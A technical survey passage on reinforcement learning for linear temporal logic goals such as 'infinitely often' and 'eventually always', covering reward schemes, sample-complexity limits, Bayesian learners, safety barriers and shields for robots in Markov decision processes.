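In the two-action example, B had the higher average reward. Their method excludes that example by assuming that every state of the MDP is reachable from every other. If the agent could escape B's trap and choose again, it would repeat B until it succeeded. Doing so would satisfy GF p almost surely and earn the maximum average reward of 1, so B would be the right choice.

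The assumption works the same way in general. Suppose a policy depends only on the current product state and has the highest average reward, which is above zero. If some of its runs ended in a loop without visits, the agent could raise its average by leaving that loop for a better one. So every run must end in a loop with visits, and the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The argument requires every product state to be reachable from every other, and the automaton can break this property even if the MDP has it. Take (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), where the agent first guesses which of the two will hold. After the automaton jumps to one accepting state, it can never reach the other. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and gives the agent a penalty. Resetting is harmless only for absolute liveness specifications, in which the part of the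 trace before the last reset can't affect the result. For GF p alone, the automaton has a single state, so a reset changes nothing.

The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. Let f be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among policies that keep resetting. The proof requires a penalty above 1/f, which again depends on the unknown environment. In the main experiments, eight of the ten benchmarks used the default penalty of 1, and the other two used 2 and 150.

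The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward instead of discounting future rewards, as ordinary Q-learning does. Its estimate of the best average reward converges only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and other conditions hold.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with those of Hahn's and Bozkurt's teams on small benchmarks, mostly grids and rings. In the comparison without episodes, they drew 200 random learning-parameter settings for each method and benchmark and trained for 10 million steps with each setting. On many benchmarks, none of the settings worked for the older methods. With the new method, some settings produced a policy that satisfied the requirement with probability 1 on every benchmark. The design of this comparison favours the new method, since the older ones rely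 on resetting the environment.

When the older methods were allowed to reset the environment, all three methods found optimal policies, as a model checker confirmed. The new method never reset it, so it had to recover from its own mistakes. It trained fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and tied on a fourth. On a small frozen-lake grid it took 1.0 seconds, compared with 20.2 for the Hahn team's method and 9.9 for the Bozkurt team's. On a double grid it took 16.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the Hahn team's method and 3.1 for the Bozkurt team's.

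The same team also handles an external reward that the agent should maximise while satisfying the formula. The earlier example with ever-growing gaps showed that the exact optimum can require unlimited memory, so their construction aims for a policy close to the optimum. At each step, with a small probability, the agent is called on to prove that it can still make a visit, and it then receives a penalty at every step until it makes one. If the calls are rare enough, they reduce the external reward only slightly. On all seven test problems, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1. Its average external reward was within 0.004 of the optimum on six of them and 0.1 below it on the seventh, a problem with vessels.

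For GF p and FG p, the assumption of mutual reachability can be relaxed slightly. The MDP may also contain states that the agent will eventually leave permanently whatever it does, such as a loading bay it passes through once, but it still may not contain a pit without an exit. This seriously limits the method for safety-critical agents, because its guarantee covers only environments in which every mistake can be undone.

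### Deep methods

The methods so far store a value for each pair of state and action, which is impractical for camera images or continuous positions. Neural networks can handle such inputs, but visits are often so rare that the network has little to learn from.

Voloshin and colleagues reuse each step to get more training data from it. They know the whole automaton, so they can work out what a step would have done from every automaton state. If the robot reaches its charger when the automaton is in "site next", the step makes no progress, but it would have from "charger next", and they store both versions. The robot can therefore learn to reach the charger and the site separately, before it has ever completed a round. This replay clearly sped up learning on four of five tasks, including one of the form FG p, but had little effect in a driving simulator. They judged the final policies mainly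 by looking at the paths, and they say that calculating satisfaction probabilities in continuous environments is an open problem.

Newer methods train one network for many formulas. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which trains a network on single subgoals of the form "reach this label and avoid those". Given a new formula, the method builds the automaton, searches it for loops through an accepting state and passes the network one subgoal at a time. A recurring task then becomes an endless sequence of short ones. If the agent takes too long to reach a subgoal, the method switches to another that also leads to acceptance.

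The experiments covered six infinite tasks, three in a 7 × 7 grid of letters and three in a continuous world of coloured zones. Each test episode was ten times as long as a training episode, and the figures are averages over five training runs with 100 episodes each. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL are two earlier methods for the same problem.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 1 | 209 | 143 | 42 |
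| Letters, 2 | 102 | 48 | 23 |
| Letters, 3 | 55 | 19 | 10 |
| Zones, 1 | 55 | 30 | 30 |
| Zones, 2 | 33 | 16 | 15 |
| Zones, 3 | 8,136 | 7,337 | 5,584 |

For GF tasks, the score is the number of cycles completed in an episode, such as one visit to every required zone. For FG tasks, it is the number of consecutive steps for which the condition has held when the episode ends. The last row appears to be the FG task, judging by the size of its scores, and the others appear to be GF tasks.

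On the GF tasks, GenZ-LTL completed about 1.5 to 2.9 times as many cycles as DeepLTL. The FG result is less clear because GenZ-LTL's lead of about 800 steps is smaller than the standard deviations, which are about 1,500 and 2,000. The scores also leave out episodes in which the agent entered a forbidden area. Those made up at most 7% of episodes for GenZ-LTL, but nearly 40% for DeepLTL on two of the zone tasks.

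None of these scores measures the probability of satisfying the specification. An agent that completes 55 cycles and then gets stuck forever scores the same as one that would have kept cycling. The FG score would be low for the vessel that drifts off 1% of the time, since its final unbroken stretch averages about 100 steps. But a vessel that drifts once in a million steps would score close to the maximum, although it also satisfies FG p with probability 0.

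*PlatoLTL* also counts visits on infinite tasks, over episodes of 2,000 steps. In one of these tasks, a robot arm must move a cube back and forth between two positions forever without ever carrying it to two others. The robot arm's reported success rates of 76% to 97% are for finite tasks only, so they don't measure performance on GF or FG.

It contributes a way to reward progress between visits. The designer supplies a rough measure Φ of how close the agent is to its next subgoal, such as the distance between the gripper and the cube. Each step earns an extra reward of γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over a whole run, these extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. For FG tasks, the jump has no distance of its own, so the method uses the distance to the condition that must hold afterwards. This guides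 the agent to the right place before it declares the permanent phase.

### Can any reward represent GF p exactly?

With a fixed discount factor below 1, no bounded reward computed from the labels seen so far can represent GF p correctly in every environment, however much memory the reward uses.

1. Suppose two traces from the same starting state have different returns, and call the one with the higher return x and the other y.
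2. Change x after some late step so that p is never true again, and change y after the same step so that p is always true.
3. Discounting makes the effect of late steps as small as we like, so if the step is late enough, the changed x still has the higher return. But it now violates GF p, and the changed y satisfies it.
4. Build an environment in which one action produces the changed x and another the changed y. The agent chooses the first and violates the formula.

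The only exception is a reward that gives every trace the same return, from which the agent can learn nothing. The environment in step 4 is finite and deterministic, so the failure is not caused by randomness or an infinite state space. The proof also works for FG p with the same changes to x and y.

Eventual discounting avoids this argument because it doesn't discount the time between visits. A run with infinitely many visits earns more than a run with finitely many, however late the visits come. Eventual discounting therefore ranks satisfying runs above violating ones for every γ in a deterministic environment. But the difference in return shrinks as the number of visits on the violating run grows, and random outcomes can then reverse the order, as when C beat B.

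Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022) proved a more general negative result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. As Kazemi and colleagues summarise it, no translation from general LTL formulas to discounted rewards can both preserve optimal policies and be robust. Robust here means, roughly, that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues left open whether average rewards could do better.

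According to Kazemi and colleagues, Le and colleagues (2024) showed that any LTL formula can be translated into an average-reward objective that preserves optimal policies, and that a learner can approach this objective through a sequence of discounted problems. Unlike the method of Kazemi and colleagues, this one isn't restricted to absolute liveness specifications, but it does use episodes.

This is consistent with the two-action example, where B had the higher average reward. That example gave one point per visit, but other rewards are possible. One alternative gives a point at every step of any loop that contains a visit, including the steps between visits. The averages are then 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which equal the satisfaction probabilities. To assign this reward, the algorithm needs to be given the loops the agent can stay in. The formula doesn't contain that information, so it has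 to come from the designer's knowledge of the environment or from the agent's experience. The approach through discounted problems reaches an optimal policy only in the limit.

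## How much can finite experience establish?

A learning algorithm has only a finite record of what the agent did and what happened next. For GF p and FG p, a finite run cannot determine whether the full infinite trace satisfies the formula, and any finite number of runs can miss a rare transition on which the satisfaction probability depends.

### Monitoring a single run

A monitor reads a trace one step at a time. It reports "satisfied" once every continuation would satisfy the formula, "violated" once none would, and "undecided" until then. For F c, it reports "satisfied" at the first visit to the charger, and for G ¬h, it reports "violated" at the first step in the pit.

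The monitor never reaches a verdict on GF p or FG p, because whether either formula is true doesn't depend on any finite number of steps. Neither formula is therefore monitorable under the usual definition, which requires that after every finite beginning, some finite continuation would produce a verdict.

The robot's full requirement, G ¬h ∧ GF c ∧ GF i, is monitorable because the robot could enter the pit at any time, and the monitor would then report a violation. But that is the only verdict the monitor can reach, so it never reaches one for a robot that parks in an empty stretch of corridor. A designer who knows that a formula is monitorable still has to check which violations the monitor would catch.

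A monitor that also has a model of the environment can detect some violations from a finite trace. If the pit has no exit and no charger in the model, the monitor can report a violation of GF c as soon as the robot falls in. This verdict depends on the model as well as the trace, so it is wrong if the pit has an exit that nobody has found.

### Testing in episodes

Tests end, so a designer may be tempted to evaluate the formula on the finite trace. A variant of LTL called LTLf does this, with the same operators but a last step. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, cite De Giacomo and co-authors (2013) for LTLf and note that its goals amount to reaching a target. Suppose the steps of a trace run from 0 to n:

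- GF p requires p to be true at or after every step. At step n, only step n itself remains, so p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at step n, it lies ahead of every earlier step.
- FG p requires p to be true from some step up to step n, which includes step n. Conversely, if p is true at step n, that step can serve as the starting point.

Both formulas therefore reduce to "p holds at the last step", which makes LTLf a poor test of either one. On a dry floor, a robot that shuttles along the 12-move corridor is at its charger at steps 0, 24, 48 and so on. It passes a test of GF c that ends at step 240 but fails one that ends at step 250. A robot that ignores the charger until step 228 and then drives straight there also passes the test that ends at step 240. The conjunction GF c ∧ GF i is impossible to satisfy, because the robot would have to be at both ends of the corridor at the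 last step.

Researchers usually count visits instead. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) score an agent on GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂ by the number of cycles it completes during a test. They also report a satisfaction probability of 100% for a cart that must balance a pole, avoid unsafe zones and visit a position infinitely often. They class this task as finite-horizon, so the 100% can only apply to behaviour during the tests.

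### Why more runs don't settle it

The learner may not need a verdict on any single trace if it learns a good policy. The usual standard for learning one is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. It must do so in every environment, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions.

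Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. "p is true now and at the next step" is finitary, but GF p, FG p, F p and G p are not. The obstacle isn't specific to liveness, since even the safety requirement "never enter the pit" has no PAC guarantee in an unknown environment.

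The argument uses two MDPs. Each has a start state, a goal and a trap, and the agent can never leave the goal or the trap. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions, and either action leaves it in the start state with probability 1 − θ. In one MDP, action 1 otherwise leads to the goal and action 2 to the trap. In the other MDP, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which MDP it is in.

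1. In each MDP, always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1.
2. Any policy's probabilities of reaching the goal in the two MDPs add up to 1, because whatever leads to the goal in one leads to the trap in the other. If ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
3. Until the agent sees a move out of the start state, its data have the same distribution in both MDPs. In at least one of them, its chance of returning a good policy is then at most one half.
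4. With N samples, the probability of seeing no such move is at least (1 − θ)^N. The overall failure probability in one of the MDPs is therefore at least half of that.

Keeping the failure probability down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − θ)

If θ is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of seeing the informative transition in 10,000 tries, so it does little better than guessing. For δ = 0.05, it needs at least 2.3 million tries. If θ is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion. Because θ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every environment.

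If p is true only at the goal, then GF p and FG p both hold exactly when the agent reaches the goal, so the same pair of MDPs rules out a guarantee for either formula. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues build similar pairs in which the agent can go round a loop any number of times without settling whether the formula holds. The result holds even if the learner can start a simulator from any state.

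A fixed horizon removes the problem because a transition too rare to observe then has little effect on the probability of success. If the task is to reach the goal within 10,000 steps and θ is one in a million, the right action succeeds about 1% of the time and the wrong one never does, so a learner with a tolerance of 5% can choose either. Over an infinite run, however, the right action is certain to succeed, while the wrong one still never does.

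This also limits what a designer gains by adding a deadline. The bounded form G F≤k p sets a deadline for each visit, but it still applies at every step of an infinite run, so it isn't finitary. The requirement "a charger visit in every window of 90 steps for the first 10,000 steps" is finitary because it covers a fixed number of steps.

Yang and colleagues checked the effect with existing algorithms, including the two-discount method of Bozkurt's team. They varied θ from 0.1 to 0.001 and estimated how often each algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. Every algorithm needed more samples to succeed reliably as θ fell. The user doesn't know θ, so they can't tell how many samples are enough.

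The theorem is a worst-case result, and learning may well succeed in a given environment. If θ is 0.05, the lower bound for δ = 0.05 is only 45 samples. But the learner cannot tell from its data whether it is in this environment or a much harder one.

### What an unseen transition does to GF and FG

The pair of MDPs treats GF p and FG p alike, but other unseen transitions don't. Suppose a policy has kept p true throughout training, and the training data contain no exit from the states where p holds. An exit with probability one in a million per step may still exist:

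| What the data missed | P(GF p) | P(FG p) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| a rare exit with a certain way back | 1 | 0 |
| a rare exit with no way back | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is certain to return to a state where p holds each time it leaves, the probability of FG p drops from 1 to 0, while that of GF p stays at 1. If a fixed share of exits, such as one in ten, ends in a trap from which it can't return, the agent eventually falls into the trap and both probabilities are 0.

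For example, a reinforcement learning agent might control a vessel with two engine modes. One mode holds position perfectly, while the other lets the vessel drift off with probability θ per step. After drifting off, the vessel always returns at the next step. The agent isn't told which mode is which, and it has to use one of them whenever the vessel is in position.

Under GF p, the choice of mode doesn't matter, because both modes satisfy the formula with probability 1. Under FG p, the vessel must eventually stop using the faulty mode. Its data don't distinguish the modes until it has seen a drift, so the argument for the pair of MDPs gives the same lower bound on N. FG p therefore has no PAC guarantee here, even though the vessel can recover from every drift.

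If every state is reachable from every other and p is true in at least one of them, an agent that acts at random satisfies GF p almost surely without learning anything. For example, the corridor robot that tosses a coin at each step satisfies GF c ∧ GF i almost surely. On a dry floor with a wall at each end, its round trips take 312 moves on average instead of 24, so it could still learn to make them shorter.

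This advantage depends on the designer knowing that the agent can always recover. If the environment may contain a trap, GF p is as fragile as FG p.

The data do support claims about finite missions. If the agent sees no exit in 10,000 tries, it can rule out exit probabilities above about 0.0003 with 95% confidence, since a larger probability would produce at least one exit in more than 95% of runs of that length. If the exit probability is at most 0.0003 per step, the chance of losing p during a 100-step mission is at most about 3%. But the record can't show that the exit probability is exactly zero, which FG p requires of a policy that stays in those states.

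Littman and colleagues relate this to the simulation lemma, a standard result for discounted rewards. By this lemma, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly optimal in the environment. LTL has no such lemma, because an arbitrarily small error in one probability can change the best satisfaction probability from 0 to 1.

### Knowing the smallest probability

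Finite experience can rule out an exit with high confidence if the designer knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, then 459 tries without an exit show with 99% confidence that there is none. With a lower bound of one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tries. This many tries are needed for each action in each state.

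Such a bound is easy to justify in a simulator with explicitly specified probabilities, but much harder to justify for a physical robot, where a fault that occurs once in a billion steps is always conceivable.

Wagner and colleagues show how many samples a learner needs for constrained recurrence. Here the agent maximises the probability of one recurrence condition while meeting a required minimum for another. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs a number of samples per state and action of order

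1/p_in + B/ε²

The three quantities are:

- **p_in** (p in their notation) is the smallest nonzero probability of a transition inside a maximal end component.
- **B** is the longest expected time, over all starting states and all deterministic policies without memory, before the agent enters a set of states that it then keeps revisiting forever.
- **ε** is the tolerance. The policy may fall short of the best probability by at most ε, and may miss the required minimum by at most ε.

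The algorithm first finds the maximal end components from the transitions it has observed, then merges each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay here forever". The remaining problem is to reach the right merged state. With B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 40,000. The first term is only 100 if p_in is 0.01, so the second dominates, but the first rises to 1,000,000 if p_in is one in a million.

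For reaching a goal that the agent can never leave, B/ε² is enough, because B already accounts for any rare route to the goal. If the agent can reach the goal only through a transition with probability one in a million, it tries for a million steps on average before it settles, so B is at least a million. In a recurrence task, the agent can leave and re-enter a target state forever. A rare transition within such a loop doesn't delay when the agent starts revisiting the same states, so B can stay small even when the transition is very rare.

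An example from Wagner and colleagues shows that the bound can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. One action leads with probability 1/2 to a target state that the agent never leaves. Another leads to a region where the agent enters a different target state with probability β per step and later comes back out. If β is 0, the first action is best and succeeds with probability 1/2. If β is positive, however small, the second action visits a target infinitely often with probability 1. Every policy settles within two steps, so B is 2 in both cases. To come within 1/8 of the best success probability, a learner has to find out whether β is zero, which takes on the order of 1/p_in samples.

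The algorithm may have to return a mixture of policies, like the coin toss that decided whether the vessel would anchor. In another example from Wagner and colleagues, the agent can wait forever or take an action that leads with equal probability to a target or a trap. It must avoid the trap with probability at least 0.9. The best mixture waits forever in 80% of runs and takes the action in the other 20%, so it reaches the target with probability 0.1.

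### Does the bound cover FG?

The theorem covers recurrence, and Wagner and colleagues leave general LTL formulas to future work. It applies directly to FG p only where p, once false, stays false. Avoiding a trap forever is one such case, and it requires only B/ε² samples.

A designer could turn any FG p task into a recurrence task by using the product with a Büchi automaton, but B and p_in would then have to be computed for the product. For the vessel that drifts off with probability one in a million and always returns, drifting and returning form a loop in the original MDP, so B is small and p_in is one in a million. In the product, the vessel enters a dead end if it drifts after declaring its last failure, and reaching that dead end takes a million steps on average. B is therefore at least a million, and at ε = 0.05 the second term is at least 400 million.

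For a single formula FG p, a method with the same two stages appears to need fewer samples. Once the learner has observed every transition inside the maximal end components, it can also identify which actions could make p false there. It can then find the smaller end components where p is always true, and maximise the probability of reaching a maximal end component that contains one. This again takes on the order of 1/p_in + B/ε² samples, or about a million for the vessel.

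If this is right, the two formulas need about the same amount of experience once the designer has valid bounds, but they differ in what happens when a bound is wrong. If the true drift probability is a thousand times smaller than the assumed minimum, the learner will probably not detect the drift and will choose to hold position. That policy satisfies FG p with probability 0 and GF p with probability 1.

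Other guarantees cover FG p. Wagner and colleagues report one from Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), whose method handles all LTL formulas. It learns from runs of its own policies instead of a simulator that can start in any state. It needs on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ samples in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T measures how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16, compared with at most 4 for the constrained recurrence bound. An earlier simulator-based method by Voloshin and others (2022) needs on the order of 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴ samples per state-action pair, where p_min is a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

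In all of these results, the learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but someone has to supply another unknown quantity (p_in, B, T or p_min).

### Guessing the bound

When no lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is known, the learner can guess one and keep lowering it. At stage k, the method of Palasamudram and colleagues assumes that each of these probabilities is at least 1/2^k, and it aims for a tolerance and a failure probability of 1/2^k each. If the smallest of these probabilities is one in a million, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards.

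There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the gap between the best policy and the second best is positive. The tolerance also shrinks, and once it is smaller than this gap, any policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal. Since the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, almost surely, all but finitely many stages return an optimal policy.

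This guarantee has the form FG "the current policy is optimal", so no finite record of the learning process can confirm it, and the learner cannot detect when it has made its last mistake. In theory, the wait can also be very long. For a wet corridor with 26 product states, two actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/20, Palasamudram and colleagues' worst-case bound on the gap is about 10^−182, which the tolerance reaches only at stage 606.

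In practice, the method did far better. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the dining philosophers, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best probability only began to converge around stage 16. The policy was therefore optimal for many stages before the bounds were close enough to show it.

The method and the benchmarks concern reaching a target. Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the method extends to all LTL formulas, because these reduce to reaching a suitable set of states. For FG p (eventually always p), the method may treat a rare exit as impossible in its early stages and so choose the wrong set of states to stay in.

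Wagner and colleagues describe a similar scheme for constrained recurrence. After N samples per state and action, the scheme uses N^(1/4) as the assumed upper bound on the settling time and N^(−1/4) as the target tolerance. The policies' success probability almost surely converges to the best possible, but again there is no criterion for deciding when learning can stop.

### Bayes-adaptive learning

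A Bayesian learner replaces the single guess with a probability distribution over possible environments, called its belief, and updates it after every step. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the belief is part of the state, so the agent can predict how an observation would change its belief and plan to gather information. Hau and Abate combine this model with a Büchi automaton, so the agent tracks its position, its belief and its progress through the specification. To choose an action, it repeatedly draws a possible environment from its belief and simulates what would happen there.

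Hau and Abate tested GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂ on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. The agent completed an average of 4.54 cycles per test, compared with 3.94 for an earlier method that doesn't learn a model, and training took 300 episodes instead of 400. The difference in cycles is about as large as the spread between runs. When the planning step ignored the automaton's state, the score fell to 0.08, so tracking progress matters far more than the choice between the two methods. Hau and Abate give no bound on the number of samples and test no task of the form FG p.

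FG p would show how much such a learner depends on its initial belief. For small environments, Hau and Abate use a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect keeps a count for every possible outcome. Suppose a vessel starts with a count of 1 for "stays in position" and 1 for "drifts off". After 10,000 steps without a drift, it estimates the drift probability at 1 in 10,002. But its belief still assigns probability 0 to a drift rate of exactly zero, as it did at the start. Holding position therefore satisfies FG p with probability 0 when averaged over this belief, however long the vessel has gone without drifting.

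Other initial beliefs give other answers from the same 10,000 clean steps:

| Initial belief about the drift probability | Belief that it is exactly zero, after 10,000 clean steps |
|---|---|
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0% |
| 50% zero, 50% uniform between 0 and 1 | 99.99% |
| 50% zero, 50% one in a million | 50.2% |

The figure in each row is also the probability, according to the belief, that holding position satisfies FG p. Under GF p, that probability is 100% in every row, provided the vessel can always return. An agent that plans with discounted rewards, as Hau and Abate's does, avoids this difficulty because it gives little weight to a drift that is probably thousands of steps away.

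### Changing the objective

The remaining option is to give up LTL's infinite horizon. Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL (GLTL), in which every operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. "Always p" then requires p to be true only until the operator expires, and "eventually p" requires p to become true before it expires.

Suppose the operator expires with probability 0.0001 per step, so that it lasts 10,000 steps on average. If p fails with probability θ per step, "always p" has the satisfaction probability

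0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 θ)

This value is 1 when θ = 0, about 0.99 when θ is one in a million, and about 0.01 when θ is one in a hundred. A learner that mistakes a θ of one in a million for zero loses about one percentage point, whereas under LTL it would lose all 100.

GF p means something different in GLTL than in LTL. Once the outer operator expires, the robot no longer has to return to its charger, so it can satisfy the formula by charging for long enough and then never charging again. The inner operator adds a random deadline for each visit. A designer who wants a deadline may welcome this, but must then choose the expiry rates as part of the specification.

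*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains why such changes help. An objective that scores each trace is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee, because the learner can ignore everything after step H. GF p is not uniformly continuous, because it scores each trace 1 or 0 and the steps after any H can change that score, so no H works for a tolerance below 1.

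GLTL meets the condition, according to the 2023 paper, and so does the reward scheme from Bozkurt's team with any fixed pair of discount factors. With factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, roughly the first 46,000 steps determine the score to within 0.01.

Eventual discounting doesn't meet this condition. A run with no visits in its first H steps may still have infinitely many, which gives a rescaled score of 1, or none, which gives 0. In the pair of MDPs with a goal and a trap, where each step at the goal counts as a visit, a policy's rescaled return equals its probability of reaching the goal, so the impossibility argument applies unchanged. The same is true of random termination without ordinary discounting. Yang and colleagues say that their proof method also covers the scheme of Hahn's team, but this is true only if the scheme discounts ordinary steps as well.

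The discount on ordinary steps therefore makes learning from finite data possible, but it also makes the reward an inexact substitute for GF p. For any fixed discount factors, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward after a known number of samples. Whether that policy also nearly maximises the probability of GF p still depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

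## Can it be combined with a safety constraint?

The robot's full requirement, G ¬h ∧ GF c ∧ GF i, rules out both a robot that never moves and one that ignores hazards. In some environments, though, no policy can satisfy it.

The corridor with a ramp beside the pit was one example, but a much smaller risk has the same effect. If every trip to the site carries an independent 0.001 chance of entering the hazard, the robot survives 1,000 trips with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. The joint requirement still has probability 0 under every policy, because it requires infinitely many trips. A policy that parks at the charger therefore scores the same as one that drives into the pit.

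In a finite MDP, the robot can meet the joint requirement with positive probability only if it can reach, without touching the hazard, an end component that contains the charger and the site but no hazard. Its regular trips between the charger and the site must therefore carry no risk of touching the hazard.

If the hazard is a pit with no exit, GF i has probability 0 even without the safety constraint, because the robot eventually falls in. The conflict between liveness and safety is easier to see when the robot can leave the hazard. Suppose h means that the robot is on a walkway reserved for people, and that it slips onto the walkway on one trip in a thousand. Shuttling satisfies GF c ∧ GF i with probability 1 but G ¬h with probability 0, while staying at the charger satisfies G ¬h with probability 1 but GF i with probability 0.

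### Relaxing the requirement

One approach is to let the agent violate the formula but penalize it for doing so. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, call a task infeasible if every policy satisfies it with probability 0. In their example, a robot must visit two regions infinitely often, but obstacles surround one of them. The usual product MDP then has no end component in which the robot can satisfy the formula, so a reward for accepting transitions cannot lead the robot to one.

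In their relaxed product MDP, the agent chooses at each step both its movement and the label that the automaton reads, which may differ from the true one. The violation cost is the number of propositions in the true label that would have to change to permit the automaton's move. The agent first tries to satisfy the relaxed acceptance condition, then to keep the expected discounted cost low. In the example, it keeps visiting the open region and once per round reports a visit to the blocked one, at a cost of 1.

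This breaks the tie between policies, but the penalty doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. For the robot near the walkway, a false report of a site visit adds a penalty of 1 in every round. A step on the walkway also adds 1, but it happens on only one trip in a thousand, so the average penalty is 0.001 per trip. Driving therefore has the lower average penalty. To reverse that choice, the designer would have to make the penalty for a step on the walkway more than 1,000 times the penalty for a missed visit. A designer who won't accept any trade-off between the two should relax only GF i and keep G ¬h strict. This robot would then stay at its charger.

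Another reply is to limit the risk over a stated period. If the risk of an accident is 0.001 per trip, a limit of 1% allows 10 trips and a limit of 5% allows 51. To make 1,000 trips within the 1% limit, engineers would have to reduce the risk to about one in 100,000 per trip. The length of the period also matters. If the limit is 1% per month and resets each month, a robot that always uses its full allowance has about an even chance of an accident within 69 months.

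A finite safety limit needs a finite goal, such as the number of site visits or a bounded form of recurrence. Constrained recurrence keeps the infinite horizon, but if the robot must avoid the walkway in at least 90% of runs, the best policy sends it out in a tenth of runs and leaves it parked in the rest.

### Staying safe while learning

Even if some policy satisfies the whole formula, the agent doesn't know that policy at the start, and if it explores freely it may enter the hazard long before finding it. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) sets out an early framework for this problem. Its specification has the form G safe ∧ φ, where φ is any LTL task without the "next" operator, such as GF c ∧ GF i. The learner must maximise the probability of satisfying the whole formula in the limit and keep the robot safe throughout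 training.

The task part uses a reward with two discount factors, similar to the scheme in Bozkurt et al. The safety part uses a barrier function B of the state, which is zero or positive exactly when the robot is safe. A limit on how fast B may fall keeps it from becoming negative.

For example, let B be the distance to the pit in metres, and suppose B may fall by at most half its current value per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. The distance shrinks at most exponentially, so it never reaches zero.

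Cai and Vasile consider a robot whose motors have a known effect on its motion, but which is also moved by an unknown disturbance, such as a slope. They estimate this disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function from data and gives a margin of error. The barrier rule then has to allow for errors within that margin.

Suppose the slope pulls the robot towards the pit at 0.2 metres per second, but the robot knows only that the pull is between 0.1 and 0.3, so it must allow for 0.3. At 2 metres from the pit, it may drive towards the edge at no more than 0.7 metres per second, and within 60 centimetres it must steer away. The slope still carries it forward, but never closer than 20 centimetres. Once the data have lowered the upper limit to 0.21, it can approach to 2 centimetres. If the inspection site is 10 centimetres from the edge, the safety rule makes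 GF i impossible at first, but possible once the robot has a better estimate of the pull.

Cai and Vasile prove that the robot stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^n, where n is the number of state variables and δ is the chance that the error margin for any one of them is wrong. With δ = 0.01 and four variables, this is about 96%. The bound can cover an infinite run because the disturbance is a fixed function, so each margin is either right or wrong for the whole run. The example with a 0.001 chance of the hazard per trip is different because every trip carries a new risk.

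At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies the barrier rule. Sometimes the motors are too weak for any correction to work, so the optimiser is allowed to break the rule slightly, at a large penalty. The proof then shows only that the system stays within a somewhat larger set of states than the original safe set, so a designer who relies on it should leave a margin for the difference.

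Corrections alone would teach the learner nothing about safety. It would keep proposing dangerous actions, and its policy might stay close to the edge of the safe set. Cai and Vasile therefore change the training data whenever the optimiser steps in:

- The learner receives a negative reward in proportion to the correction.
- The automaton moves to a "violated" state, as if the robot had really entered the hazard.
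- The training data record the action that the learner proposed instead of the one that the robot carried out.

The learner is penalized even when a correction prevents an accident, and these corrections should shrink to zero over time. Cai and Vasile report near-perfect success rates in several simulated robot environments.

All of this assumes that the task and the safety requirement don't conflict, which excludes the case of the robot near the walkway. The barrier can't detect such a conflict. If the only route to the site is unsafe, the barrier keeps the robot away from the site forever, so the robot satisfies G safe but violates GF i.

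### Why ordinary shields leave out liveness

A shield enforces a specification at runtime by changing or blocking an agent's actions. Most shields enforce only safety. The designer supplies a model, and an algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid the hazard forever. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this set and permits all others.

No finite series of actions violates GF i, so a shield can't enforce it by blocking only the actions that are individually harmful. Such a shield would let the robot wait forever.

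A safety shield can also prevent progress. Suppose the learned policy always tries to reach the site by a dangerous ramp, although a longer safe route exists. The shield blocks the ramp and substitutes a safe action. If that action is "stay", the policy chooses the ramp again on the next step, and the robot never moves. The shield may also let the robot through a one-way door into a room that is safe but has no route to the site.

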